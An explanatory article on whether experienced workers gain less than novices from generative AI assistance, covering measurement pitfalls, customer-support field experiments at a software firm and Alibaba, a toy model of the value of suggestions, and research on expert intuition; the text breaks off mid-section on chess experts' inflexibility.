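# Whether experienced professionals gain less from AI assistance than novices

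## What it means to gain more or less from AI assistance

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, code, images or advice in response to written requests. Many people now use them at work to draft documents, answer customers, analyse data or come up with ideas. Researchers who measure the effect of this help rarely find the same benefit for everyone, and much of the debate is about whether people who have done a job for years gain less than people who have just started. The answer matters to employers deciding who should get the tools and to the people who design them.

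In many experiments, beginners and weaker workers improve most with AI assistance, and the gap between them and their stronger colleagues shrinks. Dang and Nguyen (2026) call such results levelling in *Verified, not generated*. A well-known example is customer support, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found in *Generative AI at Work* that the newest and least skilled agents gained most.

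Other experiments show the reverse, called widening, in which strong performers improve, weak ones gain little or get worse, and the gap between them grows. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI business adviser, for instance, high performers gained and low performers lost. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) review both bodies of work in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* and describe the one showing widening as smaller. The type of task may explain part of the difference. According to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less-skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while higher-skilled people tend to benefit more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

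Some of the disagreement, however, is because "expert" and "gain" mean different things in different experiments.

### Four meanings of expertise

Researchers distinguish experts from novices in at least four ways. Experience is time spent in an occupation or job, usually counted in months or years. Baseline performance is how well a person does the task before getting AI. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, whatever the person's job title. Practice with AI tools is how used a person is to instructing a model and to judging and correcting its output.

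A worker can have long experience but low baseline performance on a particular task. Suppose a retail chain asks two employees to explain a fall in sales from a spreadsheet. One has been a manager for twenty years but has only just started to analyse data. The other is in her second year as an analyst and excels at it. The manager has far more experience, but the analyst has the higher baseline performance on this task. Which of them has more domain expertise depends on the domain, since the analyst knows data and the manager knows shops. Either of them might have used a chatbot every day for the past year. If an AI assistant helps the manager much more than the analyst, a researcher who sorted people by years of work would correctly report that the more experienced worker gained more, while one who sorted them by baseline performance would correctly report levelling, because the weaker performer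 gained more.

In real workforces, years of experience are also an imperfect guide to skill. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a field experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. All were novices by experience, with less than a year in the job. Yet among the agents who later received the tool, average customer ratings before the experiment ranged from about 2.2 out of 5 for the bottom fifth to about 4.0 for the top fifth. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, used 28 survey questions on data-science skills to measure the domain expertise of 20 professionals at a large technology company. One product manager with three to five years in the role scored above four of the five data scientists, while a senior designer with more years in post scored lowest. Autor and Thompson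 (2025), in *Expertise*, make the same point by defining expertise as the capability to perform specific tasks, so that a task can be expert work in one occupation and inexpert work in another.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from AI predictions on chest X-rays. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had university students teach themselves a technical subject, some with ChatGPT and some without. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained from ChatGPT, but skill in prompting it and filtering its answers did. The finding about skill calls for some caution, because Anand and Idan describe their measure of it as a self-assessment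 in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another.

### How to measure a gain

Much of the evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the tool. This should make the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference in their results is the effect of the tool.

Which workers seem to gain most from AI assistance can depend on the outcome measured. Ni and colleagues recorded speed, customer ratings and the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify a problem in every performance group, and cut it most in the middle fifth, by about 11%. Ratings rose most for the weakest fifth, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale, but fell by 0.3 for the strongest fifth. Repeat contacts hardly changed, except for a small increase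 among the strongest. The ratings gap narrowed partly because the strongest agents' ratings fell, so a narrower gap does not imply that everyone is better off.

Gains also depend on when they are measured, because AI can greatly improve a person's output while they use it but add little to what they can do alone. Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve and compared people with more and less formal education. They report gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average and let researchers compare effects across tests with different scales. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of half a standard deviation moves an average person past roughly 69% of the original group. With the AI assistant, the less educated participants gained 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated gained 0.83. On follow-up questions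 without the assistant, the less educated kept an advantage of 0.17 standard deviations over similar people who had never had it, while the more educated showed a small gain that chance could explain.

Even for one outcome at one moment, who gained more can depend on how the gain is calculated. Suppose a novice goes from 60 to 80 on a 100-point scale with AI, and an expert goes from 90 to 95.

| Measure of the gain | Novice, 60 to 80 | Expert, 90 to 95 |
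|---|---|---|
| Points | 20 | 5 |
| Percentage increase in score | 33% | 6% |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 20 of 40, a half | 5 of 10, a half |

Suppose AI raises a novice's score from 60 to 80 out of 100 and an expert's from 90 to 95. The novice gains four times as many points, and the gap between them falls from 30 points to 15. But both halve their errors, so the novice still makes four times as many as the expert. If the expert had reached 96, the expert would have removed 60% of their errors, compared with the novice's 50%, while gaining only 6 points to the novice's 20. Measuring gains in standard deviations doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on the choice of standard deviation. Dividing both gains by a common standard deviation of 20 points gives the novice a gain of 1.0 and the expert 0.25. If novices have a standard deviation of 20 points and experts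 5, dividing each gain by the group's own standard deviation gives both a gain of 1.0. Cruces and colleagues avoid this problem by using one standard deviation for everybody, that of less educated people without AI.

The choice of measure has also changed conclusions in education and medicine. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) compared two measures of improvement on the science test scores of 4,551 students. One was the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved, as in the last row of the table above, and the other was the gain in standard deviations. The paper found that the two measures led to different conclusions about which students had learned more, and that the share-based measure favoured groups with high starting scores. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) gives a medical example.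 Ultrasound scans cut the rate of hip treatment from 97% to 68% among infants whose doctors strongly suspected a problem, and from 32% to 28% among those whose doctors moderately suspected one. The two effects differed sharply in percentage points, but as ratios they did not differ by more than chance would allow.

White and Elbourne recommend choosing the scale before seeing the data. They also note that a change of scale can usually remove the difference when both groups benefit by different amounts, but never when one group benefits and the other is harmed. Findings that strong or weak workers got worse are therefore stronger evidence of unequal effects than findings that one group merely gained less. For an employer with one licence to hand out, percentage points are often the natural measure, since twenty fewer mistakes in a hundred are worth more than five. This holds only if novices'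 and experts' mistakes are about equally serious.

### Ceilings

A test can't measure much improvement in people who already score near its maximum. If AI would raise both a novice and an expert by 20 points, a scale that ends at 100 will show a gain of 20 for the novice but only 10 for an expert who started at 90, so the novice will seem to have gained more. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises 14 experiments on what people can do unaided after using AI. In one of them, the groups with and without AI both scored near the top of the exam and the difference between them was close to zero, which is weak evidence about whether the tool had an effect. Researchers can check for this problem by looking at whether assisted scores bunch at the maximum. Cruces and colleagues did this and found that scores with AI were still well spread out.

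Stronger students may gain less from AI assistance because the test leaves them little room to improve, or because the assistance offers little they don't already know. Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course in which students received AI-generated study materials that a tutor had checked. The weakest students benefited, but the benefit disappeared above the 60% mark. The average mark was near 70%, so most students still had room to score higher. Dang and Nguyen suggest that the materials covered the core content, which stronger students had already learned, and added little on how to apply it to unfamiliar cases. If so, the stronger students would also have gained less on a harder exam.

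### Regression to the mean

Any single test score reflects both ability and luck. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) models an ordinary year with no AI involved, in which chance alone gives the difference between a student's two exam scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. People who score unusually low or high on one test will therefore tend to score closer to the average on the next, an effect called regression to the mean.

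Regression to the mean makes AI appear to narrow the gap between weak and strong workers when researchers sort them by one noisy pre-test. Suppose that everyone in a firm has a true level of 70, but on the pre-test the unlucky half averages 62 and the lucky half 78. On the next test, both halves average 70 even without AI, a rise of 8 for the low scorers and a fall of 8 for the high scorers. If AI adds 5 points to everybody, the changes become plus 13 and minus 3, and the tool seems to help weak workers and harm strong ones. A randomised control group corrects this error because its low scorers also rise by 8 and its high scorers also fall by 8. Subtracting these changes leaves the true gain of 5 in each half.

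Anand and Idan's data show why it matters to subtract the control group's improvement. Among students who studied without AI, those with the lowest pre-test scores improved most, so researchers without a control group could have credited the chatbot with that improvement. But a control group prevents this mistake only if people stay in it, and 20 students dropped out of this one, compared with 9 from the group with AI.

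When the same people work both with and without AI, researchers can measure baseline performance on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between poor unaided performance and large benefit when they used the same X-rays for both measurements. When they used separate sets, the link shrank enough that chance could explain it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data with more radiologists, 227 in all, and also used separate cases. Less accurate radiologists gained more, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The link doubled in size and passed the threshold once Martin accounted for how closely each radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy. AI may therefore have narrowed the gap between radiologists somewhat, but on average it raised accuracy by only half a percentage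 point.

### Comparing groups that are too small

Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large, by convention less than one time in twenty. A gain that is significant for novices but not for experts doesn't show that AI helped novices more, though readers often take it that way. If novices gained 8 points, give or take 5, and experts gained 6, give or take 7, only the novices' gain is clearly above zero. But the difference between the two gains is 2 points, give or take nearly 9, so experts may well have gained more.

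Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, give the example of a hypothetical drug trial. The drug cuts deaths by 27% among 500 older patients and by 29% among 260 younger ones, yet only the result for the older patients is statistically significant, because the younger group is smaller. The right way to compare the groups is an interaction test, which tests the difference between the two effects. Here it finds no evidence of a difference (p = 0.89, where a value below 0.05 would count as significant).

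*Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* suggests a ceiling effect to explain why a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI assistance, while one with only 15 years but a higher baseline did not. With one radiologist on each side, the comparison cannot separate a ceiling effect from differences in temperament, luck or trust in the AI.

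Interaction tests need large samples. If a sample splits evenly into novices and experts, the difference between their gains is twice as uncertain as the average gain, so detecting a difference as large as the average gain takes about four times as many people. Ma and colleagues compared 8 experts with 12 novices and rightly present their findings as hypotheses for later work. Small samples also undermine claims that two groups gained equally. Anand and Idan found no significant interaction between pre-test scores and access to AI (p = 0.2), but with 179 participants they could easily have missed a moderate one, and their exploratory plot suggests that students who knew least at the start got no extra benefit from the chatbot.

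## When the assistant supplies what skilled workers already know

One explanation for levelling is that an AI assistant passes on what the best people in a workplace already know. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a small-business owner who tells a software company's help desk that she can't track her employees' hours during business trips. Only the premium version has this feature, so the agent should look for a fault if she has that version and tell her to upgrade if she has the standard one. An agent who has seen the question many times will check the version first, while a new one may spend a long time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

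Traditional software can pass on a skill only if somebody first writes it down as a rule. Much of what good customer service agents do is hard to write down, such as knowing when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. A language model doesn't need the rule, because engineers can train it on many past chats labeled by outcome. The model learns which questions and phrases tend to come before a solved problem, and then suggests them to every agent. These suggestions give new agents something they lacked, while the best agents would have written roughly the same thing anyway.

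If this account is right, the weakest and newest workers should gain most and the best should gain little. Weaker workers should also start to write like stronger ones, and everyone should gain most on problems they have rarely seen.

### The customer-support study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT. The assistant's developers gave extra weight in training to chats by the company's top performers. It suggested replies and links to internal documents, which agents were free to ignore. It offered nothing on topics with too little training data.

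The company assigned the assistant at random only in a pilot with about 50 agents. It had a limited number of licences, and every agent needed a three-hour training session that only two people could teach, so members of the same team got access in different months, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared the change in each agent's performance after getting access with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have the tool. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if the two groups' performance would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

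Managers could have violated that condition by choosing their strongest people first, and agents who got the tool were already solving more problems per hour than those who never got it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the date when an agent's employer, office and team began using the tool, which depends less on that agent's own performance. The estimated gain was larger. The pilot gave similar results, although the researchers had no records of its control group, so they compared the pilot agents with everyone else.

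Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems that agents solved, already 82%, hardly changed, and neither did customer satisfaction.

The gains varied widely with agents' skill and experience. The researchers ranked agents on an index of speed, solved problems and customer satisfaction over three months. With the assistant, the weakest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change. The researchers also compared agents of different skill with the same time in the job, and agents of similar skill with different time in the job, and found that skill and experience each affected the gain. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 solved problems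 per hour, and agents with more than a year in the job gained none. New agents with the assistant reached 2.5 solved problems per hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

With the assistant, top agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The results were much the same for the most experienced agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may distract top agents, or tempt them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Over the months, top agents increased their use of the suggestions at the same pace as weaker agents, even though they gained less from them.

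Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. To check, the researchers plotted problems solved per hour for weak, middling and strong agents. This rate rose in all three groups after they got access to the assistant, whereas regression would have lowered the strong group's rate. But the check covers only this rate, so regression may still explain part of the small drop in the top agents' quality.

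### Did the knowledge move?

The gains also varied by topic in a way that fits the explanation. Half of all chats were about payroll and taxes or account access, and even a new agent usually knows how to reset a password. The assistant shortened these chats by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics by 14%, but chats on the rarest topics by only 11%, probably because the model had few past cases to learn from.

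The researchers then compared topics that were equally common overall, so the model had similar amounts of training data on each. The assistant saved the most time on the topics each agent had met least often, 15% compared with 10% on the most familiar ones. An experienced agent may therefore still benefit on the few problems she rarely sees, even if her average gain is close to zero.

Agents' wording changed too. The researchers used software that scores how similar two sets of messages are in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Weak and strong agents' messages scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it. One agent's messages from different months scored about 0.67, so the assistant closed roughly half the gap to that level. Weak agents' wording changed more than strong agents' did, which fits the idea that the weak moved towards the strong. Agents'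 English also became more fluent, especially in the Philippines.

Similar wording is weak evidence of learning, however. When agents all send lines from the same model, their messages will become alike even if nobody has learned anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because a change in what customers ask about could also change how agents write.

Software failures give a better test. The assistant occasionally stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. During outages about a month after agents got access, they handled chats not much faster than before they had the tool. During outages after three months, they were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

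This is good evidence that some agents learned from the assistant, but it has limits. Failures were rare, and the chats that happened during them may have differed from the rest. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the agents solved the problem. Agents who followed the suggestions closely may also have already been quicker learners.

Passing on good practice in this way depends on strong agents continuing to produce it. If they increasingly send the model's suggestions, later versions of the model will have fewer original solutions to learn from. The study found no sign of this, since agents who started later, with a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as earlier starters. However, the study was too short to show whether the problem would develop over time.

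### Better ratings for the weak, worse for the strong

In the Alibaba experiment, Ni and colleagues studied a similar tool among 5,940 agents who handled returns, refunds and other order problems. They randomly chose 2,895 of the agents to get the assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Early in a chat, the assistant showed the agent a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed next step, such as speeding up an exchange. The agent could send these suggestions with one click, edit them or ignore them. Agents used them in about a fifth of their chats.

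On average, access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 8%, shortened chats by 1%, and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The table shows the effect of access for each fifth of agents, ranked by their customer ratings before the experiment.

| Agents, by earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Customers who returned with the same problem within three days |
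|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | −6% | −6% | +0.81 | no clear change |
| Second fifth | −10% | no clear change | +0.19 | no clear change |
| Middle fifth | −11% | −2% | +0.08 | no clear change |
| Fourth fifth | −7% | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Strongest fifth | −4% | no clear change | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

Weak agents' customers were much happier but just as likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules fix what an agent may offer a customer, and the assistant added no new options. The assistant probably helped weak agents run the conversation better rather than find better solutions. The chat records fit this explanation. Agents who used the assistant replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages, including at the end of the chat, where the tool played no part. Their customers wrote shorter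 messages, sent fewer pictures and more often just confirmed what the agent had said.

Ni and colleagues think the strongest agents' ratings fell because the tool disrupted an already effective way of working. Alibaba's agents handle between two and three chats at once and have to switch between them. The researchers estimated that if the strongest fifth of agents used the assistant in every chat, their time away from a given chat would rise by about 27%. It would not rise for any other group. The strongest agents would also take 9% longer to reply, with the delays concentrated in the later stages of the chat, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points. When top agents left a chat, half the time they went to one that was just beginning, which is the stage where the assistant helps.

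The size of the fall makes this more plausible. The strongest agents used the suggestions in only about 18% of their chats, against 39% for the weakest. For their average rating to fall by 0.28, each use must have lost them roughly 1.5 points out of five, which is a lot for two lines of suggested text. If switching caused the fall, some of the lost points may have come from customers left waiting in other chats.

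Ni and colleagues also looked for other causes. Strong agents handled similar kinds of cases to weak ones, and the assistant's diagnosis matched the problem the agent finally recorded about as often for both groups. Strong agents took no longer to decide whether to use a suggestion, and they had no more chats open than strong agents without the tool. But the rise in time away from the chat is significant only at a looser threshold than usual (p < 0.1), and Ni and colleagues describe their evidence only as consistent with disruption.

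The agents in this experiment had been in the job for about four months on average, so long experience can't explain the harm to the strongest fifth. A person can develop an effective routine within a few months and do worse when a tool interrupts it.

### Levelling by pasting

An assistant can also narrow the gap without teaching anyone new skills. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations. Everyone did one task unaided, and then half of them got ChatGPT for a second. ChatGPT cut the time they took by about 40%. People who had written poorly on the first task improved most, while the best writers saved time but wrote no better than before.

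Noy and Zhang found that most participants with ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing. Much of the narrowing must therefore have happened because the same model wrote most of the texts. Similarly, Cruces and colleagues found that people who used the assistant intensively did well on a business problem no matter how much time and effort they put in themselves.

Whether workers learn from the AI or paste its output affects what their work looks like in bulk, though it may not matter to an employer who only wants the text. The University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* describes an experiment at the equipment manufacturer Liebherr, where some employees had a generative AI tool and a control group did not. They looked up information, summarised documents and developed new ideas. The tool sped up many of the tasks, but its effect on quality depended on the type of task. Employees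 with the lowest baseline performance gained most, and the gap between the best and worst performers narrowed.

The results also became more alike. *The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), a partner in the project, treats this as a possible loss of diversity and originality. How much it matters depends on the task. Ten employees should produce similar summaries of the same document, but their ideas for a new product are much less useful if they are all the same.

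### Where to expect levelling

An assistant can raise weaker workers towards the level of stronger ones only if the model contains the knowledge that the weaker workers lack. In the support study, gains were smaller on the rarest topics, where the model had less of that knowledge. When a model gives confident but wrong answers, workers can do worse than they would without it, as happened to management consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the products and customer questions at the company they studied were fairly stable. When a product changes quickly, workers may learn outdated practice from a model trained on old chats.

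The weaker worker also has to be able to use the output more or less as it stands. Both support assistants suggested a line or two that an agent could send with one click, and the agent could soon tell from the customer's reply whether it had helped. Such limited help requires little of the user. If a draft contains errors that only a specialist would notice, the specialist benefits, and a novice who sends it unchanged may do worse than without it.

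Finally, past cases have to be a good guide to the present one. In the support study, 16 topics covered more than 90% of chats, and the company knew which of its millions of past conversations had ended with the problem solved, so its engineers could train the model on what had worked. A firm deciding whether to enter a new market has few comparable cases to learn from and may not know for years whether it decided correctly. A model can still suggest what companies in that position often do, but nobody has labelled those suggestions by whether they worked, so the person who receives them has to judge which one fits.

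## The argument that accumulated judgement reduces the need for suggestions

A sales director who has opened forty shops usually knows how she would open the next one. If she asks an AI assistant for ten ideas, she has probably thought of most of them already, and she has to read all ten to find out. A colleague in his first year may find several he would not have thought of. It seems to follow that beginners need open-ended suggestions, meaning ideas or advice on a problem with no single right answer, and that experienced professionals can do without them. This reasoning depends on judgement, the ability to tell which option suits the case and when none does, and assumes that it accumulates with experience.

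Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Experienced people produce a good option quickly.
2. Further options seldom beat it.
3. Reading and rejecting options takes time and attention.
4. So open-ended suggestions are worth little to experienced people.

Psychologists tested the claims behind this conclusion on firefighters, athletes, chess players and students, mostly long before generative AI existed. Each claim holds only under some conditions, which are often missing in business strategy.

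### One option at a time

In 1986 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting crews choose what to do when they have no time to compare plans. The commanders usually came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the commander recognises a familiar kind of fire, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out in the building in front of him. If it would work, he does it, and if it has a flaw, he adjusts it. Only if he can't adjust it does he consider the next most plausible action in the same way. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

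Chess players choose moves in a similar way. Grandmasters see the promising moves almost at once, while mediocre players often do not consider the best ones. According to one estimate that Kahneman and Klein cite, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board, and a strong player needs about ten years of serious play to learn them.

Experienced people may also notice things that an assistant can't. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers went through particular cases with them, they identified a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature and a few the opposite of those in adults. A language model trained only on published texts would have lacked the unpublished signs, and one that relied on a nurse's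 typed description would have missed whatever she noticed but couldn't put into words.

These studies are better evidence of how experts decide than of how well they decide. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion and a record of success, and study their decisions largely through interviews and observation. A commander's plan may have worked even if there was a better one he didn't think of.

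### Whether a second option beats the first

*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) tested whether athletes do better to act on the first option that comes to mind. According to *Simple Heuristics that Help Us Win* (Bennis and Pachur, 2011), teenage handball players watched a video of a match that froze after ten seconds. They immediately named the first action they thought of, such as a shot at goal or a pass to the left wing. They then had 45 seconds to study the picture, list other actions and pick the best one. Four coaches of professional-level teams rated all the options.

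The coaches judged the first options appropriate more often than the later ones. Players stayed with their first option about 60% of the time, and on average they would have done better if they had always stayed with it. Johnson and Raab argue that a player's memory links each situation most strongly to the actions that suit it, so those actions come to mind first. This works only for people who have practised enough to form the links.

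Other studies offer similar evidence. Bennis and Pachur cite *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) as evidence that options people think of earlier tend to be better. In *When to blink and when to think*, a study of 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate. The experts were also the most intuitive, so skill may explain part of that difference.

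However, the players in the handball experiment drew the extra options from their own memories. If the best option comes to mind first, a player's fifth idea is one he has already ranked below four others. An assistant's ideas haven't been ranked this way, and some may be new to him. The handball result is therefore good evidence against thinking for longer, but much weaker evidence against asking someone else.

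A person's first idea is reliably better than their later ones only at a high level of skill. In a 2022 study of 34 chess players, including grandmasters, move quality fell from the first move players thought of to the second and third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 players from the German chess federation, who were mostly weaker than the original players. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones (p = 0.16), and they kept their first move only 37% of the time.

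Stronger players listed more alternatives, although the researchers had predicted they would list fewer. Extra time also seems to have helped. On a scale where the best move scores 5, moves made under time pressure averaged 2.3 and moves made without it 2.9, although Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones. Four positions are too few to settle the matter, but these were keen players, many of whom had probably played for years, and their first idea was still not clearly the best.

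### When help gets in the way

Research on teaching gives the best evidence that unneeded help can do harm. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues reviewed experiments on teaching methods that reduce the load on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, in *The expertise reversal effect* (2003). Methods that work very well with beginners can lose their effect with more advanced learners, and some even set them back.

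Worked examples, which show every step of a solution, tend to help beginners more than experienced students. A beginner who faces an equation without help has to search for a method and soon has too much to keep in mind. A worked example removes that search. A student who already knows a method has to match the steps on the page to her own, and *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that this cross-checking can distract her from a procedure she would otherwise carry out fluently.

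An expert who reads an assistant's suggestions may have to do the same matching. The fall in customer ratings among Alibaba's strongest support agents fits this explanation, although Ni and colleagues put more weight on the time those agents spent away from the chat. The comparison with teaching is limited because the classroom experiments measured learning, while employers mostly care about the quality of the work. Professionals can also stop using the assistant, whereas students usually have to go through the material.

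Reading suggestions is also less of a burden when there is more time and more at stake. Klein's fire commanders made about 80% of their decisions in under a minute, according to the introduction to Bennis and Pachur's chapter, so even one paragraph of advice would have been too much. A company that takes three months to decide whether to enter a new market can easily spare twenty minutes to read ten suggestions. Reading time is therefore a strong reason not to give experts suggestions in fast, repetitive work, but a weak one in strategy.

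### What five suggestions are worth

A simple model combines these claims. Suppose that every option has a quality score. The user's own best option scores b, and an assistant shows k suggestions, the best of which scores M. Then:

Value of the suggestions = E[max(0, M − b)] − c × k − L

Here E is the average over many sets of suggestions. The term max(0, M − b) is the improvement over the user's own option. It is zero if no suggestion is better, because she then keeps her own. The term c is what she loses by reading one suggestion, and L is what she loses by choosing badly.

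The numbers in this example are invented. The assistant shows five suggestions, whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Reading each one takes away half a point. A novice's own best option scores 55, and an expert's scores 75.

The best of the five suggestions scores 71.6 on average. A novice who always picks it gains 16.6 points, or 14.1 after subtracting 2.5 for reading the suggestions. The expert's own option beats all five suggestions 71% of the time. In the other 29%, the best suggestion beats hers by nearly 5 points, so she gains 1.4 points on average across all cases, but loses 1.1 once reading is subtracted. Even a single suggestion would leave her worse off, since it would gain her 0.3 points and reading it would take away 0.5. The novice would keep benefiting from additional suggestions up to about the tenth.

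The table shows how these results change with a better assistant or a worse choice. Net gains subtract the 2.5 points of reading cost.

| Illustration | Novice, gross gain | Novice, net gain | Expert, gross gain | Expert, net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 60, user picks the best | 16.6 | 14.1 | 1.4 | −1.1 |
| Mean 60, user misjudges suggestions | 13.2 | 10.7 | −1.8 | −4.3 |
| Mean 60, user adopts one at random | 5.0 | 2.5 | −15.0 | −17.5 |
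| Mean 70, user picks the best | 26.6 | 24.1 | 7.1 | 4.6 |

In the second row, the user sees each suggestion's score with a random error as large as the spread of the scores. She adopts the suggestion that looks best if it looks better than her own. These errors lower the results of both the novice and the expert by a little over 3 points. The novice still comes out ahead, but the expert ends up worse off than if she had never looked, because she has overrated many of the suggestions that seem better than her own. If the expert knew how unreliable her impressions were, she would adopt only suggestions that appeared to score 90 or more, and her gross gain would be about 0.2 points. An expert who discounts advice heavily may therefore be acting sensibly.

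A novice who adopts suggestions at random still gains if the average suggestion is better than what he would do alone. If the suggestions averaged 50, he would lose 5 points.

The expert's loss depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the suggestions averaged 63 instead of 60, she would break even. The variety of the suggestions matters even more. If the mean stayed at 60 but the standard deviation doubled to 20, her gross gain would rise from 1.4 points to about 10, because only the occasional excellent suggestion helps her. An assistant that offers five versions of the same sensible idea is nearly useless to an expert, however helpful it is to a beginner. Employees who used AI in the Liebherr experiment produced similar output, which suggests that this is a real risk.

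The model also leaves out the possibility that a mediocre suggestion leads an expert to a better idea of her own, which would make reading it worth more than its score implies.

### Experience without judgement

The model assumes that the expert's own option really is worth 75. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement for much of his career, and Klein, who spent much of his studying experts' successes, expected to disagree about when to trust experienced people's intuition but ended up agreeing on most of it. They argue that intuition becomes skilled only where the situation offers cues reliably linked to what happens next and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise describe a consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only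 under certain conditions.

Firefighting and nursing largely meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasting does not. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found that the experts predicted distant events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

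Many strategic decisions resemble the stockbrokers' work more than the test pilots'. Feedback is slow, and when it comes, a director can't easily separate the effect of her decision from the state of the economy. She may also make only a few such decisions in her career. Kahneman and Klein note that business books celebrate leaders who trusted their gut, although many of those successes owed more to luck than to genius.

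One person can have excellent judgement on some questions and little on others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well commercially but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. A director who has opened forty shops has seen forty sets of sales figures, most of them within months of opening, so her instinct about the next location deserves some trust. Her instinct about whether the company should sell online in Brazil may feel just as strong, but she has had no practice that would justify it.

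People can't reliably tell sound judgement from unfounded confidence by how certain they feel. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After an interview and some field tests, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate. An executive's feeling that she doesn't need suggestions is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't need them.

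In the model, overconfidence reduces the expert's gain whether or not she reads the suggestions. Suppose she rates her own plan at 75 when it is really worth 65. If she doesn't read the suggestions, she misses a possible net gain of 4.6 points. If she does, she turns down those that score between 65 and 75, and her net gain is only 1.8 points.

But poor feedback limits the assistant as well as the executive. Kahneman and Klein note that simple statistical rules often beat experts in noisy environments because they apply weak cues consistently. Building such a rule requires a measurable outcome and a set of similar cases, which strategic decisions rarely provide. So doubts about an executive's judgement don't by themselves show that an assistant's ideas would improve it.

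### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

Skill can also stop people from seeing a better option. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. The smothered mate, a famous pattern that most young players learn, took five moves. The other was less familiar but took only three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit.

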